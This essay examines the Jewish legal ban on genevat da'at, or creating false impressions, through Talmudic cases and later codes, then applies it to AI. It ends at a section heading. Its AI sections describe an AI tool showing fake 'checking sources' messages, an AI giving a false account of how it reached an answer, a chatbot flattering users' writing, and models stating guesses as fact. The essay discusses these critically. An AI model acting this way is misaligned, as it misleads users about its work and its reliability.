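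Ritva thought that the Talmud discusses a gift of meat, the cut thigh, because readers might otherwise have assumed that the ban applied only to sales. Taragin explains that they might have assumed this because, if genevat da'at is a form of theft, a person who gives something away and gets nothing back can hardly be a thief. He thinks the Talmud may have rejected the assumption either because the offence isn't theft at all, or because the giver does get something, since people feel indebted in proportion to what they think a gift is worth.

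Joseph Karo ruled that the ban covers gifts (Choshen Mishpat 249:2). His ruling is consistent with both reasons, so it rules out only the view that the offence is taking money. The Kitzur seems to disagree, since it says there is no genevat da'at in a gift. But that remark comes straight after the rule about disclosing defects, and may mean only that a giver need not point out the flaws in a present.

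The lawsuit appears in the Talmud (Shevuot 39a), in a comment on a verse where God sends a curse into "the house of the thief" (Zechariah 5:4). In the translation on Jewish Virtual Library, the rabbis identify this thief as someone who steals people's minds by claiming money he knows he isn't owed and making the other man swear. Taragin asks whether the victim is the defendant or the court. The defendant seems unlikely, since he knows he owes nothing. The judges might believe in the debt, but they lose no money and feel no gratitude. Taragin suggests that forcing someone to swear may have a monetary value, which would bring the case closer to ordinary theft. Even so, the passage is good evidence that the rabbis could call a man a thief for deceiving people without taking anything from them. It is weaker evidence about the law, because they were explaining a prophet's curse.

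Maimonides discussed conjurors in his *Book of the Commandments* (negative commandment 32). Din Online's *For there is no divination in Yaakov and no sorcery in Israel* (2015) gives his examples of a man who puts a rope under his clothes and pulls out a snake, and another who throws a ring into the air and finds it in a spectator's mouth. Taragin takes this as proof that genevat da'at need not involve gain, and says that Maimonides prohibited magic because it is genevat da'at. But the main prohibition in the passage is the biblical ban on soothsaying (Deuteronomy 18:10), and Maimonides added that the conjuror *also* breaks the ban on deception. The passage shows that he thought an audience could be victims of genevat da'at, but not that he would have prohibited the tricks for deception alone.

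He may not even have thought that biblical law forbade them, since elsewhere he exempted illusionists from lashes. Din Online's *Magic in Halacha between Tricks and Sorcery* (2017) describes how later commentators tried to reconcile the two statements. Some concluded that illusion breaks no prohibition, and others that it breaks a rabbinic one. OU Torah's *Hocus Pocus!* explains that a magician may perform tricks as entertainment but may not claim supernatural powers, and cites a ruling by Moshe Feinstein, a leading American authority of the twentieth century. The misrepresentation account would predict this distinction, because both magicians fool the eye but only the one who claims powers wants the audience to leave believing something false.

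A modern ruling in the Hebrew collection is more direct than any of these cases. A doctor told Eliezer Waldenberg, a Jerusalem rabbi known for his work on medical ethics, that colleagues were changing patients' ages or leaving out parts of their illnesses in published case reports. They did this to make the reports more interesting, because hospitals hired doctors partly on the number of their publications. The doctor assured Waldenberg that the changes could not lead to a wrong diagnosis or treatment. Waldenberg ruled that the changes were still genevat da'at, and that so was leaving out a detail if the omission changed the impression the report gave. He also thought the doctors were guilty of falsehood, but that they deserved less punishment than someone whose deception injures another person. In his view, then, harm made the offence worse but was not necessary for it.

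The rulings mostly suggest that genevat da'at does not require a financial loss. Unearned gratitude explains the rulings on the dinner invitation and the expensive-looking gift, but not those on the leather or the medical reports. Misrepresentation explains all of them, so Meiri's reason is the better general account, though Rashi's better explains which social gestures are innocent.

### Harmless false impressions from AI

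Suppose an AI research tool finds an answer in two seconds, but the company that runs it has the tool display messages for another minute as if it were still checking sources. The answer is correct, and the messages don't affect the price. The user is wrong only about how much work went into the answer.

If the offence is taking money, the company is innocent unless the display leads people to pay more or renew their subscriptions. Nussbaum's argument about gratitude would make that a large exception, since companies usually want customers' goodwill for the money it brings in. If the offence is taking gratitude, the company is like the host with the barrel, because it benefits when users are impressed by work that nobody did. But this account would not cover an AI that gives a correct answer and then a false explanation of how it reached it, if the explanation makes the user no more grateful.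 On Meiri's account, the display and the false explanation are both wrong, whether or not anyone gains or loses.

The rulings on leather and medical reports are the closest halakhic precedents, and they suggest that the company should drop the display. The dispute about biblical and rabbinic law would matter if a rabbi was unsure whether users took the messages literally. He could be lenient if he followed Shneur Zalman, since no money is lost, but he would have to be strict if he followed Ritva.

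A company choosing a standard for its AI has to decide why it thinks false impressions are wrong. If it forbids only those that harm users, its own staff must judge which ones are harmless, and they have an interest in the answer. A ban on misrepresentation regardless of harm avoids that judgment, but it rules out some false impressions that users would not mind.

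## How did the law codes apply the ban to trade?

Maimonides discussed genevat da'at in two places in his code, the Mishneh Torah. In the Laws of Character (De'ot 2:6), he wrote that a person must not be "one thing with his mouth and another with his heart" (Sefaria translation). He gave several of the Talmud's cases as examples and forbade even a single word of deception. In the Laws of Sales (Mechirah 18, translated on Chabad.org), he forbade sellers to deceive buyers and gave detailed rules about grain, wine, animals and tools.

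The Laws of Character cover business as well as friendship, since their first two examples, the non-kosher meat and the sandal, are sales. They differ from the other passage in focusing on the deceiver, whose words should match his thoughts whether or not anyone loses by them. *Bnei Binyamin*, a commentary quoted in a collection of sources on Sefaria, inferred from the Laws of Character that the ban covers cases with no money at stake, because a deception that costs someone money already breaks the commandment against stealing.

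The Laws of Sales base the seller's duty on what the buyer needs to know. Maimonides' first rule for sellers requires anyone who knows of a defect to tell the buyer. This covers a seller who keeps quiet about a cracked jar. The rule about mouth and heart might not, because he has said nothing that conflicts with his thoughts.

Joseph Karo brought the two subjects together in chapter 228 of Choshen Mishpat. Zimmerman points out that the chapter also contains the ban on hurting people with words. Section 6 is the passage on hosts and sellers, and the sections after it are about merchandise. Karo took most of those rules from the end of the fourth chapter of Mishnah Bava Metzia and the Talmud's discussion of it.

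### Flaws, fresh paint and mixed grain

A seller must disclose a defect even if it makes no difference to the price, according to Sefaria's *General Rules of Business Practice*, a summary of section 6. He also may not pass off one brand as another, even if the two are equally good. A legal problem can also count as a defect. In *The Rules Governing Unfair Gain and Deception*, Shneur Zalman required a seller to tell the buyer about a pending claim on a piece of land, even if the seller had promised to cover any loss, because nobody wants to pay for land and then have to defend it in court.

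Aish, a Jewish educational website, also advises estate agents not to wait until the closing to mention a house's flaws, because by then the customer has put so much time and money into the purchase that he will find it hard to walk away.

Section 9 is about appearances. The Mishnah forbids sellers to "adorn" a person, an animal or utensils. "Person" here means a slave. The Talmud explains the rule with a story, translated in Hadran's *Bava Metzia 60*. An elderly slave dyed his hair and beard black and asked Rava to buy him. Rava declined, saying he would sooner have poor people in his household. Rav Pappa bar Shmuel bought the slave, and one day asked him for water. The slave washed out the dye and said, "See that I am older than your father."

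Sellers also could not make cattle look fatter by giving them bran water, which swelled their bellies and made their hair stand up. Butchers could not inflate intestines or soak meat. Karo repeated these cases and also forbade painting old utensils to look new.

Section 10 covers mixing produce. A seller may not hide a little bad fruit among a lot of good fruit and sell it all as good. *Mishnayos Bava Metzia Perek 4 Mishnah 11* explains that the Mishnah goes further and forbids a farmer to mix even one new crop with another, although the buyer seems to lose nothing. Maimonides and Karo both forbade mixing old grain into new, even when the old grain is more expensive. Shneur Zalman explained that old grain yields more flour, but new grain is better for a buyer who wants to store it. The buyer may therefore receive more valuable grain and still not get what he wanted.

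The Mishnah also forbids a seller to sift the waste out of only the beans at the top of a bin. Doing so is, in a literal translation of the Hebrew, "like stealing the eye", a phrase close to "stealing the mind". The beans the buyer can see are as clean as they look, but he will wrongly assume, as anyone would, that the ones underneath are just as clean.

Some of the rules guard against deception by whoever gets the goods next. If water has got into a man's wine, he may sell it in his shop as long as he tells his customers. He may not sell it to a merchant, even if he mentions the water, because the merchant might not tell anyone else. Shneur Zalman applied the same thinking to coins. A person may not keep a coin that has lost more than a twelfth of its weight, since someone could easily pass it off as a full-weight one. He should melt it down, or make a hole in the middle and hang it round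 his daughter's neck. The hole shouldn't be near the edge, because someone could cut that part away.

Rava set a limit to this kind of caution. He watered some wine from a shop, disliked the taste, and sent it back to be sold. When Abaye reminded him of the rule about merchants, Rava answered that he had added so much water that anyone would notice. The shopkeeper might add more wine to improve the mixture and then sell it, but Rava said that if people had to worry about that, "there is no end to the matter", and nobody could sell wine to a merchant at all.

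### What a seller may do

The ban on adornment does not cover new goods. Shmuel let sellers put fringes on a cloak, and other rabbis let them clean embroidered clothes or make linen look finer. Rav Pappa bar Shmuel, who bought the elderly slave, also permitted decoration. The Talmud reconciles these rulings with the Mishnah by limiting the Mishnah's ban to old goods. Decorating a new cloak makes it more attractive without hiding its age the way paint on an old pot does. Shneur Zalman added that a seller may charge more for the decoration than it is worth, because the buyer can see what he is paying for.

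For the same reason, a seller may sift all his beans. An early rabbi, Abba Shaul, forbade this, apparently because the seller might then charge too much, but the majority permitted it. The buyer can see that the waste is gone and decide what that is worth to him. He may pay extra to avoid sifting the beans himself.

A seller may also mix strong wine into weak wine during fermentation, since this improves the wine. Maimonides allowed mixing at any time if the added wine has a distinct flavour that the buyer will notice. Karo allowed mixing wherever every buyer tastes the wine before buying, but not where only some do.

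Rabbi Yehuda thought that a shopkeeper should not hand out roasted grain and nuts to children, because they would get used to coming to him and his competitors would lose trade. The majority disagreed, since a competitor could hand out jujubes. They also praised shopkeepers who undercut the market, because this lowers prices for everyone.

In the Mishnah, this is a dispute about fair competition. Maimonides permitted both practices and added that neither involves genevat da'at. The child comes for nuts and gets them. The shopkeeper has influenced him, and probably his parents' shopping too, without giving anyone a false belief.

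Karo's ban also covers gifts (Choshen Mishpat 249:2), but a giver has a lighter duty than a seller. Zimmerman writes that the giver does not have to attach the price tag, and that if he bought the present very cheaply, he may let the recipient keep thinking it was expensive. But if the recipient asks what it cost, he may not give an ambiguous answer that makes it sound more expensive than it was.

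### Three different wrongs

A customer who feels cheated may have been wronged in any of three ways. Genevat da'at is creating a false impression. Overcharging (*ona'ah*) is charging a price too far from the market price. In a sale by mistake (*mekach ta'ut*), the buyer did not get what he agreed to buy. The same sale can involve all three, but each has its own test, and only overcharging and sale by mistake give the buyer a claim to his money.

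The law of overcharging is based on Leviticus 25:14, which forbids buyers and sellers to wrong one another. Business Halacha's *What are the guidelines of ona'ah?* sets out the remedies:

- If the price is less than one-sixth too high, the law presumes that the buyer has let it go, and he has no claim.
- If it is exactly one-sixth too high, the sale stands and the seller refunds the difference.
- If it is more than one-sixth too high, the buyer can cancel the sale.

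Sellers can make the same claims when a buyer underpays. Shneur Zalman measured the sixth as a share of either the item's worth or the price paid. Charging seven coins for an item worth six is an overcharge of one-sixth by the first measure, and charging six for an item worth five is an overcharge of one-sixth by the second.

Under the Mishnah, the buyer must act within the time it takes to show his purchase to another merchant or a relative. In JTS's *Bava Metziah 4:3*, the merchants of Lod rejoice when Rabbi Tarfon raises the threshold from a sixth to a third. When he then tells them that customers will have the whole day to change their minds, they go back to the old rule.

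A sale by mistake has no such deadline. Orlian (2010) answers a reader who bought a book and found four months later that a chapter was missing. The reader could return it, even years later, provided he stopped using it once he discovered the fault. In a dispute over a used car reported on Yeshiva.co, rabbinical judges stated that a buyer can cancel a sale over a serious defect whether or not the seller knew about it.

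Halacha Online's *Damaged Goods* says that a buyer can return a perfectly good item if it is of lower quality than he ordered. But Business Halacha explains that the flaw must be one that would lead most people to return the item, so the buyer's own disappointment is not enough.

Genevat da'at has no threshold, deadline or fixed remedy. A seller who deceives a customer violates the ban even if the price was fair and the customer is happy. To get his money back, the customer has to show that he was overcharged or that the sale was based on a mistake.

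The categories overlap somewhat. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Laws of Ona'a* quotes the Arukh HaShulchan, a later code, which uses the word *ona'ah* both for high prices and for concealing a defect. The essay also suggests that a false impression can change the type of claim a buyer has. If the seller led the buyer to believe that he was paying the market price, that belief was a condition of the sale, and the buyer can cancel no matter how much time has passed.

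### A repainted bicycle

Suppose a shop buys an old bicycle, repaints it and puts it in the window among its new ones. The repainted bicycle is worth $300, and a new one of the same model costs $400. A Jewish customer buys it, thinking it is new and on sale. It matters that the customer is Jewish because Maimonides, in *Mechirah Chapter 13*, excluded non-Jews from the law of overcharging, though not from the ban on deception.

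| Rule | Price of $300 (fair) | Price of $375 (25% too high) |
|---|---|---|
| Genevat da'at | Forbidden, with no fixed remedy | Forbidden, with no fixed remedy |
| Overcharging | No claim | The buyer can cancel and recover $375, if he acts quickly |
| Sale by mistake | The buyer can probably return the bicycle and recover $300 | The buyer can probably return the bicycle and recover $375, even after the deadline for overcharging |

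Even at $300, the shop has made an old utensil look new, which Maimonides and Karo forbade without mentioning the price. The Bach's ruling on leather sold at its true value supports the same conclusion. Shneur Zalman's narrower wording forbids repainting old utensils where the price rises by more than the value the paint adds, which may not have happened here. Perhaps he assumed that buyers would infer from a low price that the item was old. Here they wouldn't, because $300 looks like an ordinary discount on a $400 bicycle, so the shop would probably still break his general ban on deceptions that cost the victim nothing.

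At $375 the overcharge is $75, which is a quarter of the value and a fifth of the price. Both are more than a sixth, so the buyer can cancel. If the shop had charged $350, he could have kept the bicycle and claimed $50 back. At $340 he would have had no claim for overcharging. Shneur Zalman thought even then a God-fearing seller should tell the customer what the item is worth, since it is unclear whether the Torah permits small overcharges or just doesn't require a refund.

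The claim of a sale by mistake depends on the difference between new and used, which most buyers would care about. It could fail if the customer should have noticed the worn gears. Authorities disagree about a buyer who could have checked but did not. In another case on Yeshiva.co, the judges adopted a view that limits such a buyer's claim, partly because Israeli sales law does the same.

The rules can apply separately. If the shop labels the bicycle "used, repainted" and charges $375, the customer is not mistaken about its age, but he can still cancel the sale because of the price. If a supplier fooled the shop into thinking the bicycle was new, the shop has not knowingly deceived anybody, but the customer can still return it.

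A private owner might be able to ask $375 without explanation. Shneur Zalman cites a view that buyers expect to pay more for someone's own belongings, because the owner would not otherwise part with them. Others require the owner to tell the buyer if the price is more than a sixth too high, and Shneur Zalman advises following them.

### What everyone expects

Old grain, watered wine and dusty lentils are deceptive only if the buyer expects something better. Maimonides therefore set out what a buyer should expect when nothing else has been agreed. The buyer must accept up to about 4% legumes in wheat, the same proportion of pebbles in lentils, and ten wormy figs in a hundred. He must also accept some dregs in oil, unless it was sold as "refined oil". A seller who exceeds the limit must clean the whole batch, not just remove the excess.

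These figures apply only where there is no local custom. Maimonides wrote that merchants in some places sold all produce clean and all wine clear, while in others they sold them half full of dregs, sand or straw. Custom can make the law stricter or more lenient, because buyers in one town may expect a few pebbles that would mislead buyers in another.

Where people sell wheat with the stones still in it, a man who takes a stone out of someone else's heap must pay for it as if it were wheat, since the owner would have sold it by measure along with the rest. He may not put it back, because nobody may deliberately add even the smallest impurity to produce. This ban is hard to explain by what the buyer can see, since the stone looks the same however it got there. Perhaps buyers accept the dirt that comes with a harvest on the assumption that nobody has added to it.

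Custom is a defence because it changes what buyers believe. The Mishnah seems to forbid mixing wines after fermentation, but people did so in the Talmud's time. The Talmud records Rav Pappa's explanation that buyers "are aware" of the practice and waive any objection. Karo likewise let sellers water wine during the pressing season where this was customary, up to the usual amount. A seller who adds more can't rely on custom and has to tell his customers.

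Common knowledge doesn't excuse a merchant who uses it to mislead buyers. Everyone knows that a grain merchant buys from many farms, so he may store all their grain in one bin. But Shneur Zalman forbade him to buy mostly from a good farm, to get a reputation for selling only its grain, and then mix in some from a bad one.

Shneur Zalman cites an authority who let butchers soak meat to make it look fatter if every butcher in town did it and everyone knew. He advises scrupulous people to avoid the practice anyway, because some meat really is fat, and a customer who knows about the soaking may still believe that his piece is naturally fat.

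The same doubt would apply if a company defended a chatbot that praises everyone's writing by saying users know chatbots flatter people. Some users do write well, so a user who knows about the flattery may still think the praise is deserved this time.

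## Must you correct a listener who misleads himself?

Mar Zutra, a Babylonian rabbi, was travelling when he met his colleagues Rava and Rav Safra coming the other way. He thought they had come out to greet him, and asked why they had gone to so much trouble. Rav Safra told him they hadn't known he was coming, but would have gone to even more trouble if they had. Rava asked Rav Safra why he had upset Mar Zutra by telling him this. Rav Safra answered that keeping quiet would have misled Mar Zutra, and Rava replied that Mar Zutra had misled himself.

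The story of Mar Zutra (Hullin 94b) is the main source on the self-deceived listener, someone who draws a false conclusion for which the other party is not responsible. His case comes close to genevat da'at because he was grateful to two people for something they knew they had not done for him. Their only defence is that he should have known better.

Ten Minutes of Talmud's *Compassion or Honesty?* (2016) treats Rava's preference for silence as a moral decision, because he had not caused the mistake and wanted to spare Mar Zutra's feelings. Rav Safra was famous for honesty, and the Talmud elsewhere applies to him a phrase from Psalm 15 about speaking truth in one's heart. In a story from the She'iltot, a later collection, a customer offered him a price while he was reciting the Shema, a central Jewish prayer. Rav Safra kept praying, and the customer took his silence for a refusal and raised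 the offer. When Rav Safra finished, he accepted only the first price, because he had already agreed to it in his mind.

Few people would hold a seller to a decision that nobody else knew about. Rav Safra may therefore have corrected Mar Zutra because he held himself to a higher standard than the law requires. The Talmud gives Rava the last word and quotes the story to support a lenient ruling.

### Meat for the soldiers

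That ruling concerns towns where all the butchers were Jewish and sold non-kosher *tereifah* meat to non-Jews. Jews there sometimes bought meat from non-Jewish neighbours, so whenever non-kosher meat was on sale, the butchers announced that meat had come into their possession "for the soldiers".

The editors asked why the butchers did not just announce a tereifah, and answered that the non-Jews would not buy it. The translation on Hadran explains that they did not want an animal that Jews had rejected. The editors then asked whether the announcement the butchers did make misled these customers, and answered that the customers misled themselves.

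This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the page. The butchers used a vague phrase because the accurate word would have lost them the sale. A few lines earlier, the editors quoted the teaching that forbids selling non-kosher meat to a non-Jew because the seller misleads him. They defended the butchers by citing a story about three rabbis, not by saying that the customers were not Jewish.

At least some customers must have thought the meat was kosher, and the butchers profited from their mistake. Otherwise the editors had no reason to say that anyone misled himself. The phrase may not have fooled everyone, because meat that Jewish butchers set aside for soldiers is probably meat that Jews won't eat, and Jewish shoppers understood it that way. Kornfeld explains that non-Jews thought it a disgrace to eat what a Jew would not buy, so the phrase may only have spared them the embarrassment of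 hearing the word *tereifah*.

### Whose fault is the mistake?

Rashi reconciled the rulings by reading a spoken lie into the cases of the meat seller and the sold barrel. The butchers' announcement includes no such lie. Gefen (2009), an Orthodox rabbi, describes Rashi's test more broadly, saying that a person is innocent if he acts normally and neither says nor does anything to suggest he is doing the other person a favour.

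Tosafot disagreed with Rashi, partly because of the wording of the rule about the barrel. In the translation on Dafyomi.co.il, they also pointed out that the editors of the Talmud were troubled that Rav Yehuda had opened already sold barrels for Ulla. If only a spoken lie broke the rule, the editors would have had no reason to be troubled, since Rav Yehuda would certainly not have told one. Rava seems to have thought that people can deceive without speaking, because he attributed Shmuel's anger at his attendant to the diluted wine the attendant served the ferryman.

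Tosafot looked instead at what the listener had reason to suspect. A guest has no reason to think that his host has already sold the barrel. But the customers should have realised that the meat might be tereifah, and Mar Zutra should have realised that two men on a road might be travelling on their own business.

Tosafot also considered another defence of Rava's silence. Rav Yehuda did not have to tell Ulla about the sale, because he would have opened the barrels for him anyway. Rav Safra likewise told Mar Zutra that he and Rava would have gone to more trouble if they had known he was coming. Tosafot replied that Rav Yehuda did open the barrels for Ulla, while Rava and Rav Safra had not come for Mar Zutra. Their goodwill did not excuse letting him believe that they had, so Rava could only argue that the mistake was Mar Zutra's own.

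Joseph Karo adopted Tosafot's test in the Shulchan Arukh (Choshen Mishpat 228:6). If a person should have realised that something was not done for him, but misleads himself into thinking it was, the other person need not correct him. Karo's example is two friends who meet on the road.

Karo wrote only that correcting a listener who misleads himself is unnecessary, but Gefen thinks it would be wrong. He imagines a man who visits a patient in hospital and runs into another patient he knows, who assumes the visit is for him. Gefen says the visitor must not correct this patient, because the truth would only hurt him, but must not imply that he came specially to see him either. Rava criticised Rav Safra for upsetting Mar Zutra, but didn't say that Rav Safra had broken a law.

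Zimmerman suggests that the test is intention, so a person may stay silent if he does not mean to deceive. This fits the case of Rava, who was only walking along a road, but not that of the butchers, who wanted their vague phrase to sell the meat. The table compares four cases as Tosafot understood them.

| Case | What the person says or does | Does he want the other to be mistaken? | Should the other know better? | Ruling |
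|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rava meets Mar Zutra | Nothing | No | Yes | Permitted |
| Butchers announce meat "for the soldiers" | Leaves out the word *tereifah* | Yes, if it helps the sale | Yes | Permitted |
| Host opens a barrel he has already sold | Opens it without explaining | Perhaps | No | Forbidden |
| Seller calls non-kosher meat kosher | Makes a false claim | Yes | Perhaps, since sellers exaggerate | Forbidden |

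The last case, about non-kosher meat, limits the excuse. Rabbenu Tam thought it concerns a seller who says the meat is kosher. Tosafot explained that the rabbis included this case to show that such a claim is forbidden. Otherwise, a reader might have thought the seller deceives nobody, because the customer knows that sellers say such things to improve a sale.

Rabbenu Tam made an exception for a claim that the listener can see is false. If a Jew gives a non-Jew a whole thigh and says he has removed the sciatic nerve, the recipient can see that the nerve is still there.

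A speaker may leave a listener's mistake uncorrected only if the listener had reason to know better. Even then, a speaker who told him something false is not excused unless the falsehood was obvious. The speaker's intention does not decide the matter, at least in Tosafot's reading. The butchers are innocent although they wanted the sale, and a host who says nothing about the barrel is guilty whether or not he planned to impress his guest.

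### Undeserved honour

The rabbis were stricter about honour. In biblical law, a person who has killed someone by accident goes into exile in a city of refuge. If the people there want to honour him, he must tell them, "I am a murderer" (Mishnah Shevi'it 10:8, translated in *Mishnayos Sheviis Perek 10 Mishnah 8*). If they still want to honour him, he may accept.

The Mishnah compares the killer to a creditor whose loan the sabbatical year has cancelled. When the debtor comes to repay it, the creditor must say that he cancels the debt, but he may take the money if the debtor insists. A commentary on the passage explains that the creditor has to say this only once and may hold out his hand for the money as he says it. The killer also has to make his statement only once.

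Ohr Somayach's *Makkot 9* traces the killer's duty to a play on words. The Torah introduces the law with *devar*, which means "matter" in that verse but resembles the Hebrew for "speak". Zimmerman connects the duty to genevat da'at, which the Mishnah does not mention here. He reports that the Jerusalem Talmud applies the rule to anyone who is honoured as a greater scholar than he is.

It isn't obvious why the killer must speak up when Rava could stay silent. Tosafot might say that the townspeople have no way of knowing what he did. But in a city of refuge a newcomer may well be a killer, so the townspeople have at least as much reason for suspicion as Mar Zutra had. A better explanation may be that Rava's silence would have spared Mar Zutra's feelings, while the killer's would spare only his own.

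In Zimmerman's example of a gift bought at a bargain, the giver may stay silent about the price until the recipient asks. The question changes the giver's duty because the recipient is now relying on him rather than guessing, so the giver would be causing the false impression himself.

The same should apply to a chatbot when a user asks, "Are you sure?" If the chatbot has no source for what it told him, a vague reply about "widely available information" would be like the giver's evasive answer about the price.

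### Confident answers

Of these cases, the scholar who gets credit for more learning than he has is the most like a chatbot that gives wrong answers as confidently as right ones. Users often believe both kinds of answer. A company could argue that users who believe the wrong ones mislead themselves, since everybody has heard that AI makes mistakes.

In *ChatGPT Is the Opposite of the Golem*, a 2023 essay for the Reconstructionist Jewish website Evolve, University of Pennsylvania computer scientist Mitch Marcus describes asking ChatGPT for his own biography. It got his field right but invented a doctorate from Stanford and an early career at the University of Texas. Marcus attributed the errors to how the system works, not to its users. He explained that it predicts which words are likely to come next, and that "Stanford" often follows "Ph.D. in computer science from".

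Marcus argued that people believe such text because they naturally assume that anything that produces language means what it says, a point he took from a paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. Human speakers intend either to tell the truth or to deceive. In his view a language model intends nothing, but readers still assume that its answers are meant to be true. Companies that sell such systems to the public are therefore deploying a technology that deceives, and he considered this wrong.

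He contrasted this with a magic act, where the audience knows it is being deceived and enjoys it. When he and other AI researchers used earlier models to rewrite the weather report in iambic pentameter, they saw it as a good trick and knew to ignore any nonsense. Most people who later used ChatGPT to look things up did not know to do this.

Marcus's argument about readers is stronger now that these systems are better, though his claim that they cannot reason is no longer true. In 2023, a user who had seen several absurd answers had good reason to doubt the next one. It is harder to say that a user should have known better when his chatbot has been right for months.

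In Jewish law, a listener's natural mistake is not always the speaker's fault. The butchers could predict what their customers would think, and the Talmud still blames the customers. The beans in the bin are a better comparison for an AI's answer. A buyer could reach in and check the ones underneath, but the Mishnah still forbids the seller to clean only the top layer. Checking an AI's answer is often harder than checking a bin of beans, especially for a user who asked because he doesn't know the subject.

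### When a model guesses

A model that doesn't know a fact can either admit this or guess. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first guesses wrongly 24 times and admits 16 times that it doesn't know, while the second guesses wrongly twice and admits 38 times that it doesn't know. Excluding these admissions, about 29% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with 3% of the second's. A user who sees a single confident answer can't tell which kind of model wrote it.

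Usually in genevat da'at, the deceiver knows the truth, but nobody at an AI company knows that a particular answer about a particular town is false. The company can know, however, that its model often answers without a good basis. If the model states a guess as fact, the user gets a false impression of how reliable it is, even if the guess happens to be right.

### Does a disclaimer help?

Google has argued in court that users must check its AI's answers. Its search engine shows an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the usual links. Two German publishers found that these summaries associated them with scams. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* reports that the court issued an interim injunction.

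Google argued that users should know not to trust AI blindly, and it relied on a line below the summary. *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?* (Boyd, 2026) quotes the line as "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses". The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as Google's own content, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). PC Gamer reports that Google had to pay 80% of the legal costs. Google said it would appeal, and a spokesperson quoted by Security Management said the decision was not yet final.

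TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* lists some of the court's reasons. The summary contained claims that were not in the search results. It also had its own structure, with a list of the supposed scam's characteristics and advice on what to do. Google had chosen to offer the AI, and only Google could influence its output.

The ruling gives only indirect support to people who believe what an AI tells them. The publishers sued over damage to their reputation and had not misled themselves. Even if Google told its users to be careful, the publishers could not make those users check. In genevat da'at, the victim is instead the person who believes the summary, and Google could say that it had at least warned him.

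The philosopher Boyd describes a listener who asks a friend for directions to a restaurant. The friend answers confidently, adds that nobody is perfect, and sends him the wrong way. Boyd thinks the friend still owes him an apology despite the warning. That seems right, but if the friend honestly believed the directions, he was careless at most. A closer comparison is a friend who has no idea where the restaurant is and makes up a route. That friend gives a false impression of what he knows, and adding that nobody is perfect doesn't correct it.

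The butchers' announcement is the best precedent for a company. The butchers also kept their wording vague for commercial reasons, and the Talmud blamed the customers for not working out what it meant. But the butchers said nothing false about the meat. An AI that gives a user a made-up fact is more like the seller who calls the meat kosher. Rabbenu Tam did not accept "everyone knows sellers exaggerate" as an excuse for that seller, so he probably would not have accepted "everyone knows AI makes mistakes" as an excuse for a company.

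He might have excused it if the user could see the error, as the recipient of the whole thigh could see the nerve. An AI that quotes its source beside each claim lets the user compare the two at a glance. With only a list of links, the user has to open the pages to discover that the claim isn't there. That is closer to the cut thigh, where the recipient can't easily tell that the nerve is still inside.

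Users also learn very little from a general warning. "AI can make mistakes" is true of a model that rarely guesses and of one that guesses whenever it doesn't know. Under Maimonides' rules on produce, buyers had to accept the usual amount of dirt because they knew roughly how much to expect. Most users don't know even roughly how much of what they read is guesswork.

The rabbis required specific disclosures. The host tells the guest that he has sold this barrel, and the killer tells the townspeople what he did. An AI could similarly say that it found no source for a date, or that it is guessing. Marcus asked for something like this in 2023, writing that systems should make clear when they fail to produce truthful output and refer users to the documents behind their answers.

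Some users do mislead themselves. If a man asks a chatbot for a short story set in his town and then repeats the plot as local history, neither the chatbot nor the company has given him a reason to believe it, so under Karo's rule the company need not correct him. The same may be true if the chatbot says plainly that it is guessing and the user takes the guess as fact.

A company choosing a standard for its AI could still ask for more than Karo did and have the chatbot correct such mistakes when it detects them. Rava's reason for staying silent was that the truth would hurt Mar Zutra. A correction might also hurt a user who believes a chatbot loves him, but a user about to cite an invented court case in a legal brief would much rather know.

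## Does the ban protect people outside the community?

Shmuel forbade deceiving "even" a non-Jew. A reader who knew the rest of the civil law might well have expected an exception for non-Jews. Sefaria's *Our Obligation to Help Non-Jews in Need* explains that the rabbis generally took "neighbour" in the Torah's laws to mean another Jew.

Under the Mishnah's law about oxen, for example, a Jew whose ox gores a non-Jew's ox pays nothing, but a non-Jew whose ox gores a Jew's ox pays for all the damage, even if the animal had never gored before. In the Talmud, some Romans object that the word "neighbour" should either exclude non-Jews in both cases or include them in both. Maimonides, quoted in *Dealing with Changes in Reality after the Sealing of the Talmud* (Bazak, 2024), defends the law by saying that non-Jewish courts did not hold owners liable for their animals, so Jewish courts applied that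 rule to non-Jews. He explains the full payment as a penalty to make non-Jews guard their oxen.

The Jerusalem Talmud records a similar complaint about a law that allowed Jews to use property stolen from a non-Jew. Rabban Gamaliel reversed the law so that it would not disgrace God's name.

The ban on genevat da'at had no such limit to reverse. It also covered deception that cost a non-Jew no money. The ferryman got a payment worth less than he thought, but the man who received the cut thigh lost nothing and was only more grateful than he should have been. Even when a Jew did not have to return a non-Jew's lost purse, he could not trick the owner into thanking him.

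### Shmuel's golden bowl

Shmuel also ruled that a non-Jew's error is "permitted", meaning that a Jew who profits from it may keep the money. Hadran's *Bava Kamma 113* gives the ruling with a story about Shmuel himself. A non-Jew sold him a golden bowl for four dinars, the price of an iron one. In Hadran's translation, Shmuel added a fifth dinar so that the seller would not notice the mistake. According to Dafyomi.co.il's *May One Swindle a Nochri?*, Rashi thought that Shmuel instead held back one of the four.

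In another story, Rav Kahana bought 120 barrels for the price of 100 and told the seller, "I am relying upon you." In the next, Ravina bought a palm tree jointly with a non-Jew and sent his attendant ahead to take logs from the thick end of the trunk, because his partner would only count them.

The same page forbids robbing a non-Jew. Rabbi Akiva derived this from Leviticus 25:50, which says that whoever redeems a Jew who has sold himself to a non-Jew must "reckon" with the owner. The redeemer may not take the slave by force or trick the owner over the price. But when a Jew and a non-Jew came to court and neither Jewish nor non-Jewish law supported the Jew, Rabbi Akiva's colleague Rabbi Yishmael allowed the judges to look for a ruse in his favour. Rabbi Akiva objected only that this would dishonour God's name. The editors inferred that he would otherwise have allowed it, and Rava reconciled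 this with the ban on robbery by distinguishing between taking a man's property and getting out of a debt to him.

The discussion began with customs collectors who took whatever they liked, which may explain some of its hostility. But that explanation doesn't cover the man with the golden bowl, who was not a customs collector.

The usual way to reconcile Shmuel's two rulings is to say that he forbade causing a false belief but permitted profiting from one that already existed. The fifth dinar doesn't fit this explanation well, since he paid it to stop the seller from discovering the truth. Shmuel may also have been less strict than his famous rule suggests, since others inferred it from his anger at his attendant.

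### Causing a mistake and keeping quiet about one

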